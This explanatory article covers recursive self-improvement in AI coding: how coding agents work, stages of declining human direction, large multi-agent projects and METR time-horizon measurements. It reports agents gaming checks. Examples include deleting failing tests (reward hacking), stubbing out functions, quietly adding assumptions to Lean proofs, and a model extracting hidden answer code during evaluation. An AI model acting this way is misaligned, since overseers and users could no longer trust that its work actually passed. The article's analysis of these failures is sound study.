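# Recursive self-improvement in software development

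## From writing code to supervising agents

In recursive self-improvement, a system changes itself so that it performs better and also becomes better at finding the next change. In software development, the idea concerns AI programs that write code. These programs are software too, so progress in writing software could help build their successors.

Programmers' work has already shifted some way from writing code to setting tasks and judging results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this change among its own staff in *When AI builds itself*, an account with figures up to May 2026. Until 2023 staff wrote code by hand. They then copied short snippets from chatbots, from 2025 let agents write and edit code directly, and by 2026 had agents that ran code themselves and passed hours of work to other agents.

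### How a coding agent fixes a bug

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can suggest a correction to a program, but somebody has to paste the correction in and test it. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read and edit files, run programs and act on the results. The programmer Willison writes in *What is agentic engineering?* that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

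The harness is the ordinary software around the model (prompts, tools, memory, control loop). Raschka argues in *Components of A Coding Agent* that when two products have about equally good models, the harness often explains why one outperforms the other. Developers can therefore improve an agent by changing either the model or the harness, and the harness is much easier to change.

Suppose a user complains that the export button in an accounting program produces a file without its last row. A developer files the complaint as an issue, an entry in the project's list of known problems, and assigns it to Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent receives the issue's title, description and existing comments, but does not see comments added after the assignment.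 It creates a branch, a separate version of the code where mistakes don't affect the main version, and opens a draft pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes the workspace as a temporary environment where the agent can explore the code, change it and run automated tests.

The loop starts when the model requests a search for "export". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then requests the file that contains the export function and finds that the function stops one row early. Raschka explains that before a harness carries out a request like this, it can check that the tool exists, that the arguments are valid, that the file is inside the project, and whether a person has to give permission. The model rewrites the faulty line and the harness runs the tests. One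 test fails because an empty table now crashes the export. The harness sends the error message back to the model, which revises the line, and every test passes on the second run.

The agent then requests a review. A person reads the changed lines and may leave a comment, which sets the agent working again. GitHub requires a person other than the developer who asked for the work to approve the agent's pull request before it is merged into the main version.

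This fix had two evaluators, a test suite and a reviewer. An evaluator is whatever determines whether a change counts as better, such as a test suite, a benchmark score, another model or a person. The test suite ran quickly but covered only the cases somebody had thought of. The reviewer could have noticed that the fix was clumsy or that nobody needed the button, but took much longer.

### Five stages of falling human direction

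Teams differ in how much of that sequence a person still directs, and there is no standard scale for it. *The 8 Levels of Agentic Engineering* (Eledath, 2026), a practitioner's guide, describes eight levels from tab completion to autonomous agent teams, but several of them are based on the user's technique, such as choosing what background text to give the model. The five stages below are a provisional ranking based only on how much people still decide when they set goals, divide work, step in mid-task, judge results and approve changes.

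| Stage | What the software does about the export bug | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Code suggestions | Proposes a corrected line | Find the fault, accept or reject the line, run the tests |
| 2. One agent, with approval of its steps | Searches, edits and tests, pausing for permission | Approve the steps and judge the result |
| 3. One person, several agents | Fixes the bug while other agents handle other issues | Hand out issues and review every pull request |
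| 4. Agents that coordinate each other | One agent assigns the bug, another fixes it, another reviews and merges | Set the goal ("make exports reliable") and check the outcome |
| 5. Agents that also choose goals and improve their own system | Weigh the bug against everything else they could do, and rebuild their own tools or model | Set outer limits and audit, if they take part at all |

Copilot cloud agent fits stage three. GitHub limits each task to one repository and one pull request, and each session to 59 minutes. A developer can start many sessions, though, and then has more code to review. Eledath warns that a colleague who still reviews every pull request by hand will hold back a teammate whose agents work overnight. Anthropic likewise reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

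That pressure pushes teams towards stage four, where agents take over the reviewing and some of the management. An agent called an orchestrator splits up a job and hands out the parts to other agents, called subagents. Raschka points out that a subagent needs enough background to do real work, but without limits it may duplicate another agent's effort, touch the same files or start more subagents.

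An OpenAI project falls somewhere between stages three and four. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team spent five months building an internal product in which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line, including tests and documentation. The team estimates that this took about a tenth of the time writing by hand would have taken. InfoQ (2026) reports that the product has roughly a million lines of code and that agents reproduced bugs, proposed fixes and validated the outcomes while engineers supplied prompts and feedback.

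At stage five, people would hand over steering to the AI. Anthropic illustrates how far off this is with the tasks its employees receive as they gain experience. A newcomer is told that the export button is broken. Someone more experienced is asked, for example, why the network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic found that Claude can often work out the method when people supply the goal, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

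Developers can also give agents varying degrees of choice over their goals. *RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for self-improving agents, has three settings. In the first, the agent gets a named benchmark and feedback on its score. In the second, it gets only a broad capability to improve and must decide what problem to tackle and what would count as progress. In the third, the agent also chooses the direction of improvement.

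A stage describes who directs the work, not whether the agents get better at it. A stage-four team could maintain the accounting program for years with the same models and harness, while a stage-two agent could rewrite large parts of its own harness with a person approving each edit.

### Iteration, self-improvement and recursion

When the agent corrected the export function, failed a test and tried again, it improved the program but not itself. Schmid writes in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that retrying is easy to mistake for learning, although the next task starts with the same agent. Willison adds that models do not learn from past mistakes, but coding agents can if people deliberately update the instructions and the harness.

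Self-improvement is a lasting change that a system makes to itself and that raises its later performance. Suppose the agent spent most of its time on the export bug finding out which tests covered the faulty function. It then writes a small tool that lists the tests for any file and adds the tool to its own harness. This change counts as self-improvement if the agent fixes later bugs in less time or with fewer attempts, but not if the tool goes unused.

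Recursive self-improvement also makes the system better at producing the next improvement. The agent used to build each tool in response to its most recent failure. Now it gathers records of past failures, picks the most common one, writes a candidate tool, tests it on old bugs and keeps it only if it helps. This change is recursive because the new procedure produces better tools than the old one would have.

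Full recursive self-improvement goes much further: an AI system would design and build its own successor, including a newly trained model, without people doing any essential part of the work. Anthropic reserves the unqualified term "recursive self-improvement" for this, and says that it has not happened and is not inevitable. Other writers also use the term for a loop that edits prompts, so the meaning of any claim about it depends on the writer's definition.

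Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put the distinctions into a compact notation. Version *k* of an agent is a model and a harness in an environment, Aₖ = (Mₖ, Hₖ; Eₖ), and a round of improvement is

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

X is what changes, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In the first bug fix, X was the accounting program. When the agent added its tool, X was the harness H. When it changed how it designs tools, X was the improver I, and the revised improver then ran the following round. Under this formula, an agent can also get stronger for many rounds without recursion, if M and H keep improving while I stays the same.

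*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a swap test that can tell these cases apart. Researchers apply the old way of designing tools and the new procedure to identical copies of one starting agent, with the same budget, then compare the two resulting agents on tasks that played no part in the selection. Of the 26 studies in the paper's sample that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, and only 4 ran one that started both improvers from the same point with matched budgets. Most such claims therefore rest on evidence that the final agent is good, which a fixed improver could also have achieved. Showing that improvements compound would require repeated swap tests in which each new improver produces a larger gain than the last.

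Schmid is stricter and counts the loop as recursive only when the system also raises the standard by which it judges its changes, without gaining the power to cheat. Chen, Zhu and Zheng treat a change to the evaluator as a separate kind of change. This distinction is useful in practice because an export agent that may edit the tests can delete the one that fails. Raising the measured score without doing the task it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Present systems mostly avoid this by keeping the evaluator where the agent cannot edit it.

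### From proof to testing

The idea of such a loop predates the software that might run it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He declined to guess what principles the later machines would use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took up the idea in the 2000s under the name "seed AI". According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he emphasized a system's growing capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks.

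Neither of them specified a mechanism, but Schmidhuber (2003) did in *Gödel Machines*. His machine starts with a program that interacts with the outside world and searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what is known of its environment, and its goal. A typical goal is to maximize u = E[Σ r(τ)], the expected total reward from the present moment to the end of the machine's life. The machine searches until it finds a rewrite and a proof that switching to it now yields higher u than leaving the program as it is. It then switches to the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber shows that such a rewrite also has higher expected reward than waiting for a better one, because leaving the program alone includes the option of searching longer.

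Requiring proof limits how the machine can improve itself. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber concedes that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements that it cannot prove.

Proving that a change will improve a coding agent is difficult for reasons more basic than Gödel's theorem. To prove that the test-listing tool helps, one would need axioms for how a language model will behave, with that tool available, on bugs that nobody has reported yet. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of why adding tools may not help: a testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse an agent in another. The paper's system therefore tests its changes instead of proving that they help. Like several other working agents, it modifies itself. It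 changes its code, runs a coding benchmark, and uses the results to guide further changes.

Testing changes by trial makes the loop practical but doesn't guarantee that each change is an improvement. A score can rise by luck, or because benchmark tasks are more alike than real ones. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that scores better at coding will be better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. This is plausible for writing tools, but knowing which tools are worth writing may be a different skill. Liu and colleagues caution that getting better at writing tools does not establish that an agent has become better at choosing them.

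### Why software is the likely first place

An agent can edit its own harness with the same tools it used on the export function. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. The model is harder to improve because it is a vast array of numbers produced by training, and nobody improves it by editing a line. An agent can edit the training code, but each trial then requires compute, the computing power for training models and running experiments. For that reason, Zhang and colleagues kept the model frozen and changed only the code around it.

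Software's other advantage is that it is easy to check. SWE-bench, a standard test of coding agents, supplies a real codebase and bug report and counts a fix as correct if the project's own tests pass, so no person has to grade it. Developers also use such checks in training, rewarding models for answers that a program verifies as correct, which has helped make models especially strong at code and mathematics. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey finds that systems that train on their own output do well where answers can be checked and get worse where they cannot. Checking can take much longer in medicine, where, as Anthropic notes, no amount of intelligence can reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades before those decades have passed.

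Automatic tests can establish that the export file now has all its rows, but they give little evidence of whether another engineer could build on the new code, and none of whether exports were worth working on.

### What counts as the "self"

In the November essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to and ties the answer to where one draws a system's boundaries. This is awkward to apply to the export agent. Within one month, its supplier could release a new model, an engineer could rewrite its instructions, the agent could add its tool, and the company could hire a better reviewer, after which bugs get fixed faster. If the "self" is the harness plus a frozen model, only the tool counts as self-improvement. If it is the whole company, any firm whose staff ever built better tools for building tools has been improving itself recursively,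 even without AI.

One reply is that recursive self-improvement never required a single system that improves itself. Good's machine, for example, designed other machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the loop can run through agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. On this view the concept still applies, but it is harder to use, because anyone who says a system is improving itself has to specify what the system includes. The paper also insists on stating how much people contribute and where.

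Salvaggio also worries about loops that really are closed. Agents today are mostly copies of the same trained model, and he compares a closed loop of them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, because the tasks they select converge without varied input. How far the analogy holds depends on what still enters from outside. In the export example, an annoyed user supplied both the bug report and the standard for a correct file. Agents at stage five would choose their own problems and would have fewer such corrections to rely on.

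## How teams of coding agents divide and join their work

One agent can fix an export button in minutes. To rewrite a company's whole accounting program in another programming language, it would have to go through thousands of files one after another, so developers divide the job among many agents. Like members of any team, two agents may fix the same bug, one may overwrite another's changes, or several may build on a piece that turns out to be wrong. Most of the evidence on how to handle these problems comes from case reports by people who ran large projects.

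### Splitting the goal

A lead agent, or orchestrator, can divide the work. Anthropic added this as a setting in its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026, as Osmani reports in *Claude Code Swarms* (2026). For the accounting program, the lead agent might give the export functions to one agent and the tax tables to another.

Splitting work among agents saves time and helps with the limits of the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic describes this benefit for a research system, not a coding one. Each subagent explores one aspect of a question in its own context window and passes only the most important findings to the lead agent.

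The parts of a program depend on each other, however, and the tax agent may need a function that the export agent is still rewriting. Prove2Me is a platform that tracks such dependencies in mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of the reasoning. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab where two of Prove2Me's four builders work, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) explains that any agent can split a statement into smaller ones, and the others can ask which unproved pieces are ready to work on.

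A compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run, can supply the task list. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. At one point the new code had about 16,000 compiler errors. A script sorted them by file within each of the roughly 100 units that Rust compiles separately, and agents worked through the lists without having to plan anything at this step.

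### Separate copies, claims and merges

In early 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler for the language C. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a simple way to keep the agents from working on the same task. Each agent ran in an isolated environment with its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by writing a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the program that keeps the shared history of the code, rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another task. After finishing a task, an agent pulled in the others' changes, resolved any conflicts, uploaded its own work and deleted the claim. The harness then started a fresh session. Conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

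Bun's agents began without separate copies of the code. About two minutes after they started on the full set of 1,448 files, one agent ran a git command that puts unfinished changes aside, and another ran the command that brings them back. Then an agent ran a command that throws unfinished changes away. A copy for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner used four copies with 16 agents in each. He also banned every git command except those that save a specific file.

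Larger teams need more infrastructure. Martin reports that when about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. For a team of 1,000, Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database that can handle many simultaneous writes. They submitted finished proofs to a shared main version, where an automatic grader checked them.

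Good file structure can prevent many conflicts. Prove2Me keeps every statement and its proof in a file that compiles independently, so agents seldom need to edit the same file. Most existing programs aren't structured this way, and in the accounting program many features would probably require changes to the same few files.

### Tests, reviewing agents and notes

Before any of Bun's new code went into the shared history, two other agents reviewed it and another applied their corrections. Sumner gave the reviewers only the changed lines, without the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught a fault in code that compiled and looked plausible. The code called a library to close a data connection, which the library does a moment later. By then Rust would already have freed the memory involved, and the library would have used it and freed it again.

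When a fault kept recurring, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. When he asked the agents to make everything compile, some replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, and others wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and both habits stopped within a few hours. Having many reviewing agents is still a weaker safeguard than it seems, because they often run on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, and agents in teams sometimes neglect checks or copy each other's cheating.

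Carlini relied more on tests and put most of his effort into them. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added an automatic check that every change had to pass. He also adapted the tests to the weaknesses of language models. Long printouts fill up the context window, so the tests printed a few lines and stored the rest in a file, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that agents could search for it. Agents can't track time and may spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got its own random sample, which stayed the same from run to run so that the agent could tell when it had broken something. Together, the agents still covered all the tests.

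Agents start each session with no memory of the last one, so a team also needs written notes. Carlini's agents kept progress files and, when stuck on a bug, a list of the approaches that had failed. Before the Bun port, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, and a group of agents compiled a second document on how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Sumner then tested both documents on three files before having the agents port the rest.

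### A central planner or a group of equals

Carlini used no orchestrator. Each agent chose its own next task, usually the most obvious one. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because every agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, because compiling it is a single huge task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

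Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, to make the task divisible, rather than by appointing a manager. A new test compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, and finding these required a further search for pairs.

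The first attempts at a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed in a similar way. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, which gave the agents a shared map of what remained to be proved.

A central plan can fail too. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, set agents to work on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an account from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which agents claimed through GitHub's issue lists. Twelve days in, dozens of agents were still producing code but completed only one milestone-type task in a whole day. Each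 remaining task turned out to contain many unsolved problems, and it was hard to tell how much progress a new proof represented. Axiom split the tasks further and required the agents to explain how the small proofs would combine into the needed result.

Some evidence favors a hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear ranking. When Cursor, a maker of programming tools, had agents build a web browser in early 2026, it was hard to keep the very large codebase coherent when coordination was too loose.

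None of the large projects ran the same model on the same task both with and without a planner, so they can't show that a planner is better in general. Their failures had more to do with how agents found work than with whether a planner directed them. In each case, the agents lacked a reliable way to find an open task that nobody else was doing and that counted towards the goal. A list of failing tests was enough for the early compiler, but proofs with thousands of dependencies needed a graph or a finely divided plan, whoever kept it up to date.

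### The projects compared

The table places the best-documented projects on the five stages of decreasing human direction. A person still reviews every change at stage three but only the outcome at stage four. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

| Project | Agents and time | AI cost | Output | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 agents, two weeks | Just under $20,000 | 100,000 lines of Rust | 4 |
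| Bun | About 64 agents at peak, 11 days | About $165,000 | About 780,000 lines of Rust | Between 3 and 4 |
| GitHub's Copilot software | Three and a half months | About $120,000 | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | Between 3 and 4 |
| Fermat, first run | Dozens of agents, 11 days | About 6 billion output tokens | 13 million lines of Lean | 4, with some steering |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 agents, 28.7 hours | About 2 billion output tokens | About 1.9 million lines of Lean | 4 |
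| Finite simple groups | Dozens of agents, 24 days | – | 43.1 million lines of Lean | Between 3 and 4 |

Carlini specified parts of the compiler's design, built the tests and stepped in when the agents got stuck, but let them choose their own tasks. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, but it has serious gaps. It relies on GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because the agents' version of that step was more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems but often failed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking code that already worked.

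The Bun port was larger and had closer supervision. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and adjusting their instructions. He also compared much of the new code with the old, and he decided when to merge it. By then every test passed on every platform, and nobody had removed or skipped any. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the old code performed a necessary step inside a check. The Rust compiler leaves its version of that check out of the finished product, so the step was missing there, although everything worked in the test builds. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 regressions and says the new version is free of 128 older bugs.

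Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the rewrite by hand. He admits that this is a guess about a project nobody would have started. It may even be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says that a rewrite planned for nine months typically takes eighteen or more, because other developers keep adding features to the old version that the new one then has to match. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, which left little time for the old version to change.

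The agents that ported Bun ran in Claude Code, which itself runs on Bun, so they rewrote part of the software they were running on. Sumner reports that versions of Claude Code since June 17 use the new Bun and start 10% faster on Linux. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than any public release. The faster start is a small self-improvement, but it isn't recursive, because it does not make Claude Code better at finding the next improvement.

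GitHub's rebuild of the software that runs its Copilot agent was similar in size. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, supported by a team, led most of the work.

In the first Fermat run, from August 7 to 17 according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told the agents which part of the proof to do soon, and they did the rest. In the second run, which had no such steering, one lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and the only messages during the run were 19 automatic reminders to the lead of how much time was left. The second run used a third as many output tokens as the first and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

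Better teamwork explains at most part of that, because the second team also had a newer model and a great deal of help from the first: 47 proved lemmas (intermediate results), the definitions, and a list of 60 statements that ended with the theorem itself. That list already divided the problem into manageable steps. The second run therefore shows that 1,000 agents can organize themselves around a good plan, but it is weaker evidence that they could have made one.

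Axiom's project involved far more people. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 human contributors. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes engineers and mathematicians directing the agents, which had to work from about 15,000 pages by some 100 authors. The agents found 34 notable places where the published argument needed changes, and the human experts were most useful where that argument turned out to be wrong. The most serious problem was a step in a 1986 proof. 机器之心 reports that the agents found a counterexample to that step. Axiom consulted two group theorists about another route, and the agents then constructed and proved a new result that completed it.

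### What the agents could test against

Nearly all of these teams had something reliable to check their work against. Bun's tests make over a million checks and are written in a different language from the program itself, so they worked equally well on the old version and the new. The C compiler team used GCC and existing test suites, and the mathematical teams used Lean. These agents could find out within minutes or hours whether a piece worked, without waiting for a person.

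Even then, agents could pass the check without doing the task. Early in Axiom's project, they often proved a statement by quietly adding an assumption. 机器之心 compares this to showing that a bridge can carry heavy trucks if its piers are strong enough, without showing that they are. Lean accepted the proofs because the conclusions followed from the assumptions. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on these added assumptions.

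Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, therefore advises readers to run further tests before trusting AI-written Lean code. For Fermat, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the theorem its agents had proved was the same as the one in Lean's main mathematical library. This was possible because people had already stated the theorem exactly.

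A correct result can still be poor. If a later team could prove Fermat's theorem in a seventh of the space, the first proof was much longer than it needed to be, even though Lean accepted it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that a badly done one would probably do lasting damage. Buzzard has a grant to formalize Fermat's theorem by more traditional means. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks the Fermat result reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

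Most software has no complete answer to check against. When agents rewrite the accounting program in Rust, they can run the old and new versions on the same accounts and compare the results. If the company asks for month-end reports that managers find easier to understand, they have no old version to match. Agents could build several designs overnight, and tests could confirm that the totals are right, but somebody would still have to show the designs to managers, who may disagree or change their minds once they see them.

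*From one Claude Code session to a team of agents* (Corwin, 2026) describes a small project of this type. Corwin's agents work around the clock on several computers to build a video game, and he merges about eight of their changes a day. He spends about an hour each night playing the game. The agents can confirm that the game works, but he has to judge whether it is fun. More agents would give him more changes to try but no more time to try them.

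OpenAI's internal product from the previous section supports the same conclusion. Its agents took five months to write about as many lines as the Bun port added in 11 days. The models differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much unclear requirements slowed the work. But OpenAI's engineers had to keep deciding what the product should do, whereas Bun's users had settled that over several years. Teams can speed up work with unclear requirements by turning those requirements into tests, though writing the tests means making the same decisions earlier. Human review becomes a bottleneck because each decision that tests can't cover has to wait for a person.

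### The projects that nobody writes up

These cases can't give a success rate for big projects that use dozens of agents, because people publish successes more readily than failures and nobody has counted the teams that gave up. Sumner set aside a week to try the port and did not expect it to work. If it had failed, he would have had little reason to write thousands of words about it. The failed early attempts on Fermat's theorem are public because a later attempt succeeded.

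Anthropic sells the models that did the work, and it or its employees wrote the accounts of the compiler, the Bun port and both Fermat runs, so the writers also have an interest in the outcome. The $165,000 for Bun is the list price of the tokens. It leaves out the salary of an engineer who had built the original and knew it unusually well. A company without such an engineer might spend the same amount and get a worse result.

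Anyone can download the C compiler or run Lean on the published proofs, so there is little doubt that the agents produced them. The reports' accounts of collisions, empty functions and hidden assumptions are also fairly credible, since they make the companies' products look worse. The reports' estimates of how long people would have taken are much less reliable.

Carlini had also given the compiler project to earlier models. The earlier Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Because the task stayed the same and Carlini reported the failures, this small series is better evidence of progress than any of the larger successes alone.

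## What task tests show about the trend

Carlini's series compared a few models on one task. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, makes a similar comparison with more than 200 tasks. It reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled person.

### How METR measures a time horizon

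In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began by working out how long 170 tasks take people. The tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours. Short ones included picking out the shell script among four files (three seconds), and longer ones included making a trading simulation run 30 times faster (eight hours). The researchers recruited professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt the tasks. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where they had no usable times, they estimated the length.

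They then ran each model about eight times on each task, and a program scored every run as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the model's chance of success. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so p is one half. With an h of one hour and a β of 0.86, for example, the curve gives 80% success on 12-minute tasks and 20% on five-hour tasks.

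METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a one-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can run. It adds that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. One reason is that longer tasks offer more chances to make a fatal mistake. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an agent with the same risk of failing in every minute of human work. Its success rate on a task that takes a human t minutes would be 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon in minutes. Its 80% horizon would then be 0.32h, or about a third of its 50% horizon.

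The measured gap is wider than that, probably because tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at the time to be 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only with the mixed group. To reach an 80% success rate, GPT-5 needs tasks short enough that few of them are ones it always fails.

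### From seconds to more than a day

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The table shows later models. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the task set to 228 and re-estimated earlier models. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), an essay by Cotra, a METR researcher.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
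|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

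METR then built harder tasks, again with answers that a program can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

Part of the early growth came from agents recovering better from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that a version of GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its 31 runs. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, though it gave up too early in 16.

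If AI were already speeding up its own development in a compounding way, the doubling time should keep shrinking. It shortened at first. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, and in January 2026 METR estimated 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The November estimate is about 110 days. The tasks have changed, so these estimates are not strictly comparable, but there is no clear sign in them that the doubling time shortened further during 2026.

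A shorter doubling time could also have other causes. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, links recent growth of roughly tenfold a year to rising spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of compute. A doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

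### Why longer horizons are harder to measure

The top of the 95% interval is about three times the bottom for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about twelve times the bottom for Opus 4.6. Long tasks are expensive to time, so there are few of them. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, and people had provided usable times for only 5 of those. The other 26 have estimated times.

To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR also needs tasks that the model fails. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. The suite was close to saturation, the point at which models do so well on a test that their scores no longer show which model is better. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

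Cheating adds more uncertainty. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

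The trend is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. If the chosen tasks are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope barely changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend by allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which the analysis could not test.

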